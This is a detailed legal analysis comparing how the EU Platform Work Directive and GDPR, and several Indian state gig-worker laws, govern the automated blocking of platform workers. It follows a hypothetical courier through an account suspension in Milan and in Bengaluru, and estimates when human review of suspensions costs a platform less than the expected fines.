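Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as data protection is concerned. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Member states set the penalties for breaches of the other articles, and these must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

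Workers must also have access to impartial dispute resolution and compensation, even after their contract has ended. Article 19 lets their representatives, and organisations with a legitimate interest, take part in proceedings on their behalf. This matters because a courier whose account is blocked may lose less money than a court case would cost.

Article 21 requires that courts and authorities be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence under its control. The preamble extends this power to confidential information for both, but the binding article extends it only for courts. An authority might have to rely on its powers under the GDPR to see that information.

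Article 20 also requires platforms to provide a private channel for workers to contact each other and their representatives, and forbids platforms to monitor it. Workers could use the channel to collect evidence. For example, couriers who suspect that the face check fails more often in poor light, or for people with darker skin, could compare their experiences there.

Governments must protect workers from retaliation for complaining or going to court. If Anita believes the platform ended her contract because she used her rights, she can ask for written grounds. If she then shows a court facts that suggest retaliation, such as a termination three days after her complaint, the platform must prove it had another reason. Governments need not place this burden of proof on the platform where the court itself investigates the facts.

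### Which countries met the deadline

No government voted against the directive in the Council in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Yet 23 of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for bringing national laws into force, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), published by EUobserver on 3 December. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Stawiska's count.

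Two days earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The difference is Lithuania. Its parliament adopted its package on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Lithuania may still not strictly meet the deadline, because the changes apply only from January, as 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports.

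All four countries must guarantee the same minimum under Articles 9 to 11, but accounts of their laws emphasise different parts of it. In Estonia, platforms must explain how automated decisions affect workers, and workers get more ways to contest those decisions, according to *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The newspaper reported in August that Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, and Wolt expected no serious changes from the bill (*Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt*, 2026). Either the two companies already do most of what the law requires, or they expect it to demand little in practice.

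Lithuania's law requires human oversight of automated decisions and gives workers more information about how the systems affect them. Lithuania also considered going further than the directive. Savickas (2026) reported in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* that the government was divided in June over whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. The directive lets software set prices as long as the platform discloses and explains how. An April draft from Lithuania's Ministry of Social Security and Labour (2026) extended the safety rules to self-employed platform workers and to other employees whose work is organised by automated systems. The business confederation LVK (2026) had already objected that such duties went beyond the directive. The chair of parliament's human rights committee said the adopted package does slightly more than the minimum,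 while the first deputy speaker conceded it might not do everything the government first planned.

Slovakia's president signed its law in October. It requires platforms to register their activity with the National Labour Inspectorate and to report how many workers they have and those workers' income and hours, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). These requirements could help inspectors find misclassified workers, but they don't give a blocked courier any information about her own case. Italy also adopted its law in time.

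The other 23 countries are at different stages. Haász writes that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and that about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026) reports that fourteen delivery workers' unions in Greece were still sending demands to the labour ministry's drafting committee in October. Poland had a draft by August, *Projekt ustawy 06.08.2026 i uzasadnienie* (2026), which would require platforms to notify the labour inspectorate before an employed platform worker starts work. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, was still asking the government for a bill that autumn.

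Unions also fear that some governments will use the directive as an opportunity to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska. Article 26 forbids governments to use the directive as grounds for lowering the protection that employed platform workers already have, but a government could still lower that protection and give another reason.

### What a worker in a late country can rely on

If Anita works in Berlin, she can't sue her platform for breaching Article 11, because the CJEU has held since the 1980s that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The platform does not yet have to give her written reasons on the day of the block, reply within two weeks or, under this directive, have a person take the decision.

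A platform worker in Germany keeps all her rights under the GDPR, including the right to the explanation that the CJEU described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and any rights she already has under German law. National courts must also interpret existing law, as far as its wording allows, to achieve what the directive requires, and this duty applies fully now that the implementation deadline has passed. A judge deciding whether a platform ended a contract in good faith could take into account that it gave no reasons, but can't use the directive to contradict the clear wording of a national law.

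Anita might also claim compensation from the state. In *Francovich* (1991), Italian workers lost wages when their employers went bankrupt, and Italy had not set up the guarantee fund that a directive required. The CJEU held that a state must compensate people for failing to implement a directive if the directive was meant to give them rights, those rights are clear from its text, and the failure caused their loss. Articles 10 and 11 seem to meet the first two conditions, since they name the person protected, the duty and often the time limit. The third would be difficult, because Anita would have to prove that a human decision or a timely review would have kept her account open, and how much she would have earned. A few weeks of a courier's pay would rarely justify such a case, though a union might bring one to set a precedent.

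The European Commission can take late governments to the CJEU, which can fine them. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged them to write the directive into national law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Interia's opinion article *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) warns that Poland could face severe penalties. Fines put pressure on governments, but the money goes to the EU, not to workers whose accounts platforms blocked in the meantime.

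## What do India's gig-worker laws require?

A courier in Bengaluru normally cannot rely on the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive, and India has no single law that provides equivalent protections. National law offers her welfare benefits and some control over her personal data. Rules on algorithms and deactivation come from the states, which share with Parliament the power to legislate on social security and labour welfare.

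### National law

The Code on Social Security, 2020 took effect on 21 November 2025, according to the compliance firm Simpliance (2025). It recognises both gig workers and "platform workers", who find gig work through an online platform. It sets up a national board to recommend and monitor welfare schemes for both groups (PRS Legislative Research, *Draft Telangana Gig and Platform Workers (Registration, Social Security, and Welfare) Bill*). Platforms help fund the schemes through a levy of 1 to 2 percent of annual turnover, capped at 5 percent of what they pay gig workers, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's guide, *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security And Welfare) Act 2025* (2025).

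The Code covers benefits such as accident insurance, maternity support and old-age protection. It does not regulate how a platform allocates jobs, sets fares or closes accounts, so a courier whose account is blocked can't use it to demand reasons or a review.

India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR and does not require companies to explain the logic of automated decisions. People can ask for a summary of the data a company processes with their consent, and can have mistakes corrected. A company must ensure that data it is likely to use to make a decision about someone is complete, accurate and consistent. If Anita worked in Bengaluru, she could argue that a false face match breached this duty, but the law would not require the platform to tell her that the face match was the problem. The government is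 bringing the law into force in stages.

### Karnataka: which decisions the act covers

Karnataka's Act 72 of 2025 applies to eight kinds of service, including ride-hailing, food and grocery delivery, logistics, healthcare and online marketplaces. It largely avoids the GDPR's problem with the word "solely" because it defines automated systems as those that make decisions by automated means "with or without human intervention". The law therefore covers a system even if an employee clicks "confirm" on its decisions. A platform could still argue that software which only recommends blocking a worker does not "make" the decision. That argument would help it less than in Europe, because the act's deactivation rules apply whether a person or software made the decision.

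Section 2(o) also defines termination broadly. It includes blocking a worker, suspending her or making her ineligible to work on the platform, "irrespective of the duration". Anita would count as terminated on Friday even if the platform restored her account on Saturday.

A fall in job offers is harder to fit into this definition, which covers "materially restricting" a worker's access to the platform. A courier who can log in but gets a third fewer offers still has access in the ordinary sense. A courier who gets hardly any offers could argue that her access is materially restricted, but all the examples in the definition involve people who can't work through the platform at all.

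A worker who loses access to her account may also lose her welfare benefits. Under Section 7, the state's welfare board can require workers to complete a minimum number of jobs in a quarter to qualify for benefits, and a courier with a blocked account can't complete any.

### Karnataka: what a platform must disclose

Section 13 requires platforms to tell workers about "the procedure to seek information" on the parameters of automated systems that affect their working conditions, including fares, earnings and customer feedback. The platform must do this in simple language, in Kannada, English or another officially listed Indian language that the worker knows. Read literally, the section does not entitle workers to the information itself.

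The 2024 draft of Karnataka's law went further. It would have required platforms to tell workers about the parameters themselves, the rating systems, and how platforms categorised workers and used their data, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2024*.

Rule 10 of Karnataka's 2025 Rules requires platforms to publish a channel through which workers can ask about fares, earnings and customer feedback, according to a law firm's note on the legal directory Legal 500. Platforms must reply within five working days, according to the law firm JSA's *Karnataka's legal leap for platform-based gig workers* (2025). Neither summary lists anything the reply must contain. A third, Legality Simplified's *Karnataka Issues Final Rules for Platform-Based Gig Workers, 2025*, mentions "clarification" on automated decisions but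 also lists no minimum content. If Anita asked why Tuesday's trip paid less than Monday's, the platform could reply that fares depend on distance and demand, and she would struggle to name a rule it had broken.

A worker could ask a court to read a duty to answer into section 13, because a procedure for seeking information is pointless if the platform may refuse to give any. But the section covers the parameters of a system, which amounts to general disclosure on request, and does not mention the reasons for an individual fare or missed job.

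Section 15 requires a platform that deducts money from a worker's pay to give the reason on the invoice for that job. But a low fare is not a deduction, so the pricing formula can reduce the worker's income without triggering this duty.

Platforms must also take measures to prevent their systems from discriminating on the basis of religion, race, caste, gender, place of birth or disability. The act doesn't require them to test for discrimination or publish results, so a driver who suspects that customers' caste prejudice is lowering his ratings, and so reducing his jobs, has little chance of proving it. Unlike Article 7 of the EU directive, the act doesn't ban the use of particular kinds of data. A commentary on the bill on MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, had called for restrictions on data that should have no bearing on allocating or assessing work, including data on workers'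 conversations.

### Karnataka: reasons and notice before a block

Under section 14, the contract must list every ground on which the platform may end it or deactivate the worker. The platform must also give valid written reasons and 14 days' notice, and follow the principles of natural justice. In Indian law, these principles broadly mean that a person should learn the case against her and be able to answer it before an unbiased decision-maker.

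Under the act, the platform should tell Anita about the failed selfie and the jump in her location while she can still work, so she could respond before losing any income. If the platform had too many couriers in her district, it could remove her for that reason only if the contract listed it as a ground and it counted as "valid". But the platform writes the list of grounds, and the act does not define a valid reason.

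Because the act defines termination widely, section 14 seems to require two weeks' notice even for a one-hour suspension. A platform that suspected a stranger was using Anita's account would have to let him continue for two weeks. The only exception is for cases of bodily harm, in which the platform may act at once and the worker may appeal.

The Rules add several more exceptions. According to JSA, a platform may terminate a worker immediately for offences against women and children, offences affecting the human body, and "material and financial fraud", and the welfare board may specify further offences. The fraud exception is likely to matter most to couriers, because a platform would probably treat a failed face check as suspected fraud. Neither JSA nor Legal 500 mentions a standard of proof the platform must meet before using the exception.

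A worker could challenge this exception in court. Government rules can't normally remove a right that the legislature granted, and the act specifically authorises rules on how workers appeal in bodily harm cases, but not on new grounds for immediate termination. The state could respond that it has a general power to make rules for the purposes of the act, and that platforms can't run a fraud check if they have to give two weeks' notice. Even if the exception is valid, Anita may still be entitled to written reasons and a hearing. The act's own exception removes only the notice period, and she could argue that the fraud exception does the same.

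Section 14 does not require a person to make the decision. Its wording would allow software to choose a ground from the contract, write the reasons and start the 14-day period. The best argument against this reading is that a fair hearing requires a person to listen, but the act does not state this explicitly.

### Karnataka: the contact person and the complaints committee

Section 18 gives every worker a "human point of contact" to ask about her rights under the act. The platform must put the contact details in her account on the app, and she may speak Kannada, English or another listed language. The contact person need not have any power to reopen an account. If a platform deactivates workers by locking them out of the app, they may also lose access to these details.

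A worker who wants the decision changed must use section 22. It creates what the act calls a two-tier system, with one tier for complaints against the platform and another for complaints against the welfare board, for example about unpaid benefits. Complaints about pay, deductions or termination go first to an Internal Dispute Resolution Committee, which every registered platform must set up. According to JSA, the worker must file within seven working days of learning of the violation.

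The committee has a senior manager as chair, two other management representatives and at least three senior gig workers. At least two members must be women. According to Legal 500, its decisions must be in writing and follow natural justice, and it should aim for an amicable solution. This is the closest Karnataka's law comes to human review, because people from both sides look at the case and can issue an "order of redressal". But the review happens only if the worker complains, and the platform's managers hold half the seats on a committee with the minimum six members. The act does not specify whether the platform or the workers choose the worker members.

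Section 22 also sets two time limits for the same committee. Subsection 4 requires it to complete its proceedings and send the worker a written report on the action taken within 14 days, while subsection 6 gives it 45 days to dispose of the same petition. For a complaint filed on 1 December, the deadlines are 15 December and 15 January. The Rules add a third limit, under which the committee must try to resolve the matter within 15 working days.

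Legal 500 and Chambers, both legal directories, treat the 14-day limit as the deadline for the report and the 45-day limit as the deadline for the final order, although Chambers gives the first period as 14 working days. This reading is workable but does not fit the text well, since a committee that has completed its proceedings has nothing left to decide. The consequences of missing the deadlines are clearer. If the worker has no report after 14 days, or is unhappy with the result, the grievance goes to the welfare board under subsection 5, so she need not wait 45 days.

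The platform does not run the board, which is chaired by the state's labour minister. The board also includes officials, four representatives of workers, four of platforms and two from civil society. According to Legality Simplified, the worker has 30 days to appeal and the board has 30 working days to decide. The full board is required to meet only once a quarter, so it could easily miss that deadline. According to Legal 500, the appeal goes to an authority designated by the board, which would avoid the problem.

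The act makes the board's decision final, although the state's High Court keeps its constitutional power to review official decisions. If each body took all the time it is allowed, a courier blocked without notice could wait two months or more for a final decision, and nothing in the act restores her account in the meantime.

### Karnataka: fines

A platform that breaks the act or the Rules risks a fine of up to 5,000 rupees, about 50 euros, for a first contravention and up to 100,000 rupees for later ones. The act does not state whether a platform that unlawfully blocks 300 couriers has committed one contravention or 300. The fines could reach about 30 million rupees if each block counts separately, but no more than 100,000 rupees if they count as one.

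The board must give the platform a hearing before fining it, and the platform can then ask the state government to reconsider. Fines go to the board, so the worker depends on the committee's order of redressal for any remedy. That order could presumably include reopening the account or paying lost earnings, but the act lists neither. Saurabh and Madhulika, labour researchers at the National Law School in Bengaluru, criticised the government's draft Rules in August 2025 for leaving enforcement "bare-boned". The final Rules add procedures but cannot raise the maximum fines, which the act sets.

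Khaitan & Co and JSA date the final Rules to 19 November 2025, but Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru newspaper, reported that the official gazette published them on 26 March 2026.

### Telangana

Telangana's governor approved the *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2026* on 25 April 2026. The act takes effect on dates that the state government chooses. Much of its wording comes from Karnataka's law, including a definition of termination that covers blocks of any length. Its definition of automated systems is slightly wider than Karnataka's because it includes systems that make decisions only "partially" by automated means.

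Section 12, like its counterpart in Karnataka, requires platforms to explain how workers can seek information about automated systems. But the first item in the act's schedule of disputes that workers may raise is a platform's failure to provide information a worker sought about these systems. That makes it much harder for a platform to argue that it only has to explain the procedure. The act does not specify how detailed the answer must be.

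Section 13 adds a right that Karnataka's act lacks. A platform must give workers 14 days' notice of any "material change" to its automated systems, and workers may leave without losing what they have already earned under the old contract. A courier would therefore learn of a new pricing system in advance, but not necessarily how it would affect her pay. The act does not define "material", so it is unclear which of the platforms' frequent software changes require notice.

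The same section protects workers who turn down jobs. In December 2025, JSA singled out Karnataka for requiring contracts to include a right to refuse tasks, and noted that Telangana's draft had no such right. Telangana's final act includes one and adds that refusal must have no adverse consequences, unless the act or its rules provide otherwise. Karnataka's act doesn't add this protection, so a platform there could argue that its software may send fewer offers to couriers who often refuse.

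A platform in Telangana may deactivate a worker only after "due enquiry", with valid written reasons and seven days' notice, and it must follow natural justice. In Indian employment law, an enquiry before dismissal usually means that the employer sets out its allegations and the employee answers them. The act does not expressly require a human decision, but if courts give "due enquiry" the same meaning, software alone could hardly conduct one.

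Platforms may skip the notice if they foresee a physical or mental threat to a customer. There is no exception for fraud, but a platform could argue that someone working on a rented account poses such a threat.

Some groups objected that rules like these would damage the flexibility that attracts students and part-time workers, according to *Beyond the app*, published on the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench. The objection is more convincing against section 13, which lets the government set standard rates of pay, than against requiring written reasons for removing couriers, which does not stop them from choosing their hours.

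But the complaints system is limited. Only platforms with at least 100 registered workers must set up an internal committee, which has 30 days to deal with a complaint. The committee hears only the disputes listed in the schedule. These include termination without notice or on grounds not mentioned in the contract, but not termination on a ground the contract mentions when the platform has the facts wrong. If a platform gave Anita seven days' notice and accused her of fraud because of the false face match, the committee might not be able to hear her complaint. The schedule also leaves out discrimination by the software.

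The act also provides no appeal from the committee to the welfare board. A government grievance officer must decide complaints within 30 days, and workers can appeal to a more senior official, but this route is for complaints about benefits and other entitlements from the board. A worker who lost before the platform's committee would probably have to go to court.

The act also sets no fine for unlawful deactivation, such as blocking a worker without reasons, notice or an enquiry. A platform that fails to pay its welfare fees is fined between 50,000 and 150,000 rupees for each of the first three contraventions, and five times the unpaid fee after that. A platform that fails to submit a return or other required information can be fined up to 50,000 rupees. A worker could argue that this second fine applies when a platform doesn't answer questions about its software, but the wording seems meant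 for reports to the authorities.

### Bihar, Jharkhand and Rajasthan

Among these state laws, Bihar's gives workers the clearest rights over algorithms. The table shows the main differences. The table's notice period for Jharkhand comes from the draft bill that PRS Legislative Research compared with the other laws in August 2025.

| State | Information about the software | Notice before deactivation | Review or complaint |
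|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan (2023) | No provision | No provision | Complaint to an official or through a portal |
| Karnataka (2025) | How to ask about its parameters | 14 days | Committee of managers and workers, then the welfare board |
| Bihar (2025) | Main parameters, ratings and the worker's own data, on request | 7 days | Platform's review mechanism, with human oversight |
| Jharkhand (2025) | Main parameters, ratings and the worker's own data | 14 days (draft) | Appeal or review within a set time |
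| Telangana (2026) | How to ask about the systems, and notice of material changes | 7 days | Internal committee, for listed disputes |

Rajasthan's law deals mainly with registration and welfare. Workers can file grievances, but the law gives them no right to information about algorithms, reasons for a block, or human review.

*The Bihar Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Safety and Welfare) Act, 2025* requires platforms to answer workers' requests for specific information in writing. Section 13(3) covers the main parameters for allocating and assessing work, the grounds for denying it, any rating system, and any categories into which the platform sorts workers, for instance by service quality or time spent logged in. Workers can also find out what personal data the platform holds about them and why it uses that data. A Bihar courier could therefore ask whether the app puts her in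 a lower category. In Karnataka, a platform could answer that question vaguely without clearly breaking a rule.

Section 13(4) entitles Anita to an individual explanation. When a platform deactivates or suspends an account, it must give the specific reasons in writing, identify the data or actions behind the decision, and allow an appeal or review within a set period. The same duties apply when a worker's opportunities for work fall significantly. This covers the month in which Anita gets a third fewer offers, a case that is hard to fit under Karnataka's definition of termination or the EU directive's article on explanations. The platform might say that fewer customers were ordering, but it would have to say so in writing and identify the data.

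Section 13(5) of Bihar's act also lets workers request a review of algorithmic and other platform decisions that affect their livelihood. The platform must set up a review mechanism with human oversight and timely resolution, but a person need not make the original decision. "Human oversight" may not require a person to review each appeal either. A company could let software process the appeals while an employee monitors the totals, and claim that it had complied. A worker could object that this is not meaningful oversight because no one looked at her case.

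The act allows platforms to remove a worker immediately if she endangers a customer. Otherwise, they must have valid, documented reasons, follow the principles of natural justice and give seven days' notice. If a platform ignores an order from the government's grievance officer or appeal authority, the welfare board can take the matter to court.

Jharkhand's act gives workers similar rights to Bihar's, according to *Negotiating digitalised workplaces*, a guide to Indian law by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. The guide describes the two acts together, listing the same rights to information about parameters, ratings and data, and to a written explanation and a chance to appeal after a block or a significant loss of work. It doesn't mention human decisions or human oversight in either state, but Bihar's act does require human oversight of reviews, so Jharkhand's may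 require it too.

Bihar's law gives less support to workers who want to organise. Under section 10(7), registered gig workers have no right to form an association under the act, but another section lets the government make rules that promote workers' cooperatives and unions. The Leaflet's *The Bihar Gig Workers Law*, an article on an Indian legal affairs site, lists the restriction on unions among the law's internal inconsistencies. The Constitution protects the freedom to form associations, so the clause may mean only that the act itself creates no such right. A platform could still cite the clause when it refuses to deal with a union, and a courier who asks about her own ratings and job offers would then find it harder to learn whether other couriers got the same answers.

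## How would the same account suspension be handled in the EU and in Karnataka?

Suppose Anita's platform operates in Milan and Bengaluru and makes the same mistake in both cities. On Thursday 3 December 2026, its software fails to match her selfie to her identity photo, detects the jump in her phone's location and wrongly flags her account for fraud. The platform suspends the account on Friday, and Anita complains the same day.

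In this example, she is self-employed, has a contract directly with the platform, and earns 500 euros a week in Milan or 6,000 rupees a week in Bengaluru. Italy adopted its law in time and must give her at least what the directive requires, so the Milan case uses that minimum. Working days are Monday to Friday, and the dates ignore public holidays.

### The case in Milan

Under the EU directive, software may flag Anita's account on Thursday, but a person must decide on Friday whether to block it. If that person looks at the two photographs and recognises the same woman in bad light, the case ends. If not, the platform can block her account at once, because the directive does not require notice. It must give her written reasons that day, and she can tell its contact person about the dark stairwell and the railway bridge.

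The platform must answer her request for review, and correct the decision if it was unlawful, by Friday 18 December. If it takes the full two weeks, she loses 1,000 euros.

Reopening the account on 18 December does not bring back that money. The EU directive requires "adequate compensation" where a platform cannot correct a decision, and Anita can argue that the two lost weeks cannot be corrected. The platform could reply that it met the deadline and owes nothing more. Article 18 gives her a better argument because it guarantees redress for any infringement of the directive's rights, even if the platform later restores the account.

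She would still have to prove an infringement that caused her loss. That is fairly easy if no person made the decision. If the reasons arrived three days late, the delay itself may have caused her little loss. If an employee looked carefully at the evidence and made an honest mistake, she would have to rely on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

If the platform rejects her complaint, Anita can go to the Italian data protection authority or to court. Neither has a fixed deadline for a final decision, although the GDPR lets her sue the authority if it gives her no update on her complaint for three months. Regulators can be very slow. The latest Uber fine came six years after the 2020 complaint that led to it, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. Few couriers would sue over 1,000 euros, but a union could bring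 the case for her.

### The case in Bengaluru

Under the main rule in Karnataka's act, the platform can't block Anita on Friday. It has to give her valid written reasons and 14 days' notice, so the earliest it can block her is 18 December. During those two weeks, she can keep working and explain what happened. If the platform accepts her explanation, she loses no work.

The platform would probably rely on the fraud exception in the Rules instead. Lawyers' summaries differ on its wording, with JSA and Khaitan & Co (2025) giving it as "material and financial fraud" and Legal 500 as "material or financial fraud". If the word is "and", the platform would have to show financial fraud, and someone who makes deliveries on Anita's account for the normal fee has not obviously cheated anybody out of money. If it is "or", deception about who is making the deliveries might be enough.

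If the exception applies, Anita loses access on Friday and has until Tuesday 15 December to complain. A courier who spends the first week trying to reach customer support could easily miss that date. The directive sets no deadline for requesting a review.

According to Chambers, workers have been able to complain through the state government's online portal since May 2026, and the portal passes the complaint to the platform's committee. A worker therefore doesn't need access to the blocked app to complain. The committee can ask her for more documents and must send her a written report by 18 December, the same day the platform's reply is due in Milan. The committee must issue its final order by 18 January.

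If the report does not arrive or does not satisfy her, she can turn to the welfare board. If she does so on Monday 21 December and the board takes the 30 working days that Legality Simplified reports, she would get a decision on 1 February 2027, 59 days after the block. By then she would have lost about 50,000 rupees.

Since the act does not mention back pay, the committee might not award any. If the platform misused the fraud exception, the loss she could prove most easily is 12,000 rupees, her pay for the 14 days' notice she should have had. Any fine would go to the board. The act leaves her claims under other laws intact, so she could also sue for breach of contract.

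### If the facts were different

Suppose the platform cuts Anita's pay per delivery by 15 percent instead of suspending her account. In Milan, it must inform her before the change, explain it if she asks, and answer a request for review within two weeks. It probably also has to give her written reasons, since pay is an essential part of the contract. But the reason may be that enough couriers will work for less. Without a minimum rate to enforce, a self-employed courier would have to accept the cut even after it was explained.

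In Bengaluru, Anita's contract must contain fair and transparent terms on how the platform calculates pay, and the platform must give 14 days' notice of changes to the contract. If the contract states only that the app sets each fare, the platform could argue that a lower fare doesn't change the terms. Anita could answer that such a contract isn't transparent. The act doesn't define a fair rate, but it gives her a rule on fair pay that the directive lacks, and she can take a complaint about payouts to the committee.

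A fall in job offers is harder to challenge in both cities. In Milan, Anita can argue that it restricts her account, so a person should have taken the decision and given her written reasons. In Bengaluru, the act's definition of termination probably does not cover it if she still receives some offers. Chambers lists the complaints the portal accepts, including suspensions, withheld pay, unfair penalties and discrimination, but does not mention a fall in offers. In either city, she needs the platform's data to rule out a drop in orders as the cause. An Italian court could order the platform to hand over that data.

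If an employee approved the block after a few seconds, the worker's position in Bengaluru would not change, because the platform owes her reasons and notice whoever decided. In Milan she would keep her rights to reasons and review, but her claim that no human took the decision would be much weaker. The Uber fine would be little help to her because, according to CNIL, the Dutch authority relied on a complete absence of human intervention. Uber disputes the decision and told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that its policies include human reviews. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight.

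Finally, suppose a customer accuses Anita of hitting him. The procedure in Milan stays the same. The platform may withhold the customer's name to protect his data, but it should tell her which delivery he complained about so that she can respond. In Bengaluru, the act itself removes the 14 days' notice for such an accusation, so Anita can't argue that the Rules went beyond the act, as she could in a fraud case. The act gives her a right to appeal but not to work in the meantime, and it doesn't specify how much evidence the platform needs before it blocks her.

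### The two regimes compared

| | EU (directive and GDPR) | Karnataka |
|---|---|---|
| General disclosure | Main factors and their relative importance | How to ask about the factors; platform replies within five working days |
| Individual explanation | For any decision that software takes or supports; written reasons for a block by the day it starts | Written reasons for a block; reasons for deductions on the invoice |
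| Human review | A person must decide on a block; platform must answer a request for review | No rule on who decides; committee of managers and workers hears complaints |
| Contestation | Data protection authority or court | Platform's committee, then the welfare board |
| Notice before a block | None | 14 days, except for bodily harm and, under the Rules, fraud and certain other offences |
| Time limits | Two weeks to answer a request for review; two weeks from the decision to correct it | Seven working days to complain; 14 days for a report; 45 days for an order; 30 days to appeal; 30 working days for the board |
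| Collective rights | Representatives get detailed disclosure and can bring cases; employees' representatives are also consulted on new systems | Workers sit on the committee and the board; the board must consult workers' associations |
| Enforcing body | Data protection authorities, courts and other national authorities | Welfare board |
| Maximum fine | 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 5,000 rupees for a first contravention, 100,000 rupees for later ones |

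The act does not require a platform to consult workers before changing its software. It refers to petitions "by or on behalf of" a worker, so a union could probably file Anita's complaint for her.

### When is checking cheaper than a fine?

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, which makes the GDPR's maximum fine for the company roughly 1.78 billion euros. That is nearly 1.8 million times the highest fine the board in Karnataka can impose, which is about 1,000 euros.

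The ceilings alone do not show whether a platform would save money by ignoring the law. For a platform that cares only about cost, properly checking every suspension is worthwhile if:

*number of suspensions × cost of one check < chance of a fine × size of the fine*

Nobody has published the number of drivers affected in the Uber case, so the figures below are assumptions. A large platform suspends 100,000 accounts a year in the EU. An employee who costs 30 euros an hour spends half an hour checking each suspension, so a check costs 15 euros. If the platform does not check, it breaks the rules for five years, and if an authority catches it, the fine is 825 million euros, as in Uber's case. Checking every suspension avoids the fine.

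Checking 100,000 suspensions a year then costs 1.5 million euros annually, or 7.5 million over five years. That is less than the expected fine if the chance of being caught is above 0.9 percent. With a million suspensions a year, the threshold rises to 9 percent. If a court halved the fine and the platform paid it six years later, with future costs discounted at 8 percent a year, the threshold for 100,000 suspensions would still be only about 3 percent.

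For most companies the real chance of a fine is probably lower than that. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists 212 in the employment sector out of 3,039. That is about 26 a year over the eight years since the GDPR took effect, for all employers in the countries it covers. But the Dutch authority has fined Uber three times since December 2023, so a very large platform with organised drivers can't assume that its chance is below 1 percent.

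The calculation looks different for a small platform. Suppose it has an annual turnover of 50 million euros and suspends 5,000 accounts a year. Checking them would cost 375,000 euros over five years. A fine at the same share of turnover as Uber's, about 1.85 percent, would be 925,000 euros, so checking would save money only if the chance of a fine were above 40 percent. The authority could fine the platform up to 20 million euros, but a fine must be proportionate, and the maximum would be 40 percent of the platform's annual turnover.

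The large platform could also avoid the fine more cheaply by having an employee click "confirm" after 30 seconds. At 25 cents per case, this would cost 25,000 euros a year instead of 1.5 million. A regulator would then have to prove that the checks were a formality. Large fines give platforms a strong reason to put a person in the process, but a weaker one to give that person enough time.

In Karnataka, a platform with 20,000 suspensions a year that paid reviewers 200 rupees an hour would spend 100 rupees on each half-hour check, or 2 million rupees a year. If the board treats all the unlawful suspensions in a year as one contravention, the platform pays at most 100,000 rupees. Checking would therefore cost 20 times the maximum fine, even if the fine were certain. At these rates, checking would save money only for a platform with fewer than 1,000 suspensions a year.

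If each suspension counts as a separate contravention, however, one fine of 5,000 rupees and 20 of 100,000 would exceed the cost of checking all 20,000 suspensions. The board would need to punish only about one suspension in 1,000, although it would have to hear the platform before each fine. How the board counts contraventions therefore matters more than the low ceiling on fines. These figures leave out the cost of the notice period, during which a platform may have to keep a real impostor on the app.

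### Notice before a block or review after it?

The main argument for the European design is that two weeks' notice would let someone on a rented account go on visiting customers' homes. The European Union describes reliable identity checks as "key" in the directive's preamble. But notice helps an honest courier more than a later review does, because she keeps her income while the platform finds its mistake.

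The less harmful design depends on how often the flags are wrong. If one flag in ten is false and each honest courier would otherwise lose 1,000 euros, notice saves an average of 100 euros per flag. But notice also lets real impostors work for two more weeks, so it does more good than harm only if each impostor causes less than about 110 euros of damage in that time. If half the flags are false, the limit rises to 1,000 euros. Platforms could estimate these error rates by checking a sample of flags thoroughly, but neither law expressly requires them to publish the results.

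When the grounds are not urgent, such as a slightly low rating or too many couriers in a district, a platform can usually wait 14 days with little harm before removing a courier. Karnataka's act requires it to wait, but the directive does not, so a self-employed courier in Milan could learn the reason and lose her account on the same day. Karnataka's basic design, which requires notice by default and allows immediate blocks in urgent cases, is better. Its weakness is that the platform makes the first decision about whether a case is urgent.

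A platform could also block a suspicious account and pay the courier her average earnings until it finishes the review, or ask for a second selfie in daylight before it blocks anyone. Neither law clearly requires either step, but a second selfie would have solved Anita's problem in a few minutes.

### A welfare board or a data protection authority?

Karnataka's board can deal with pay, deductions and blocked accounts together, while a data protection authority has to treat each problem as a question about personal data. The Italian authority has no general power to decide whether 15 percent less pay is fair. Karnataka's board also has a deadline for each appeal.

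The board's worker members know the industry, but platforms hold just as many seats and so help judge complaints against platforms. South First's *Karnataka Platform-Based Gig Workers Act, 2025 rules notified* (2026) reports that at least half of the platforms' members must attend a meeting, so the board could not meet if three of those four members stayed away. However, the Rules let the board decide matters by circulating a resolution, which might get around both a boycott and the long gaps between quarterly meetings.

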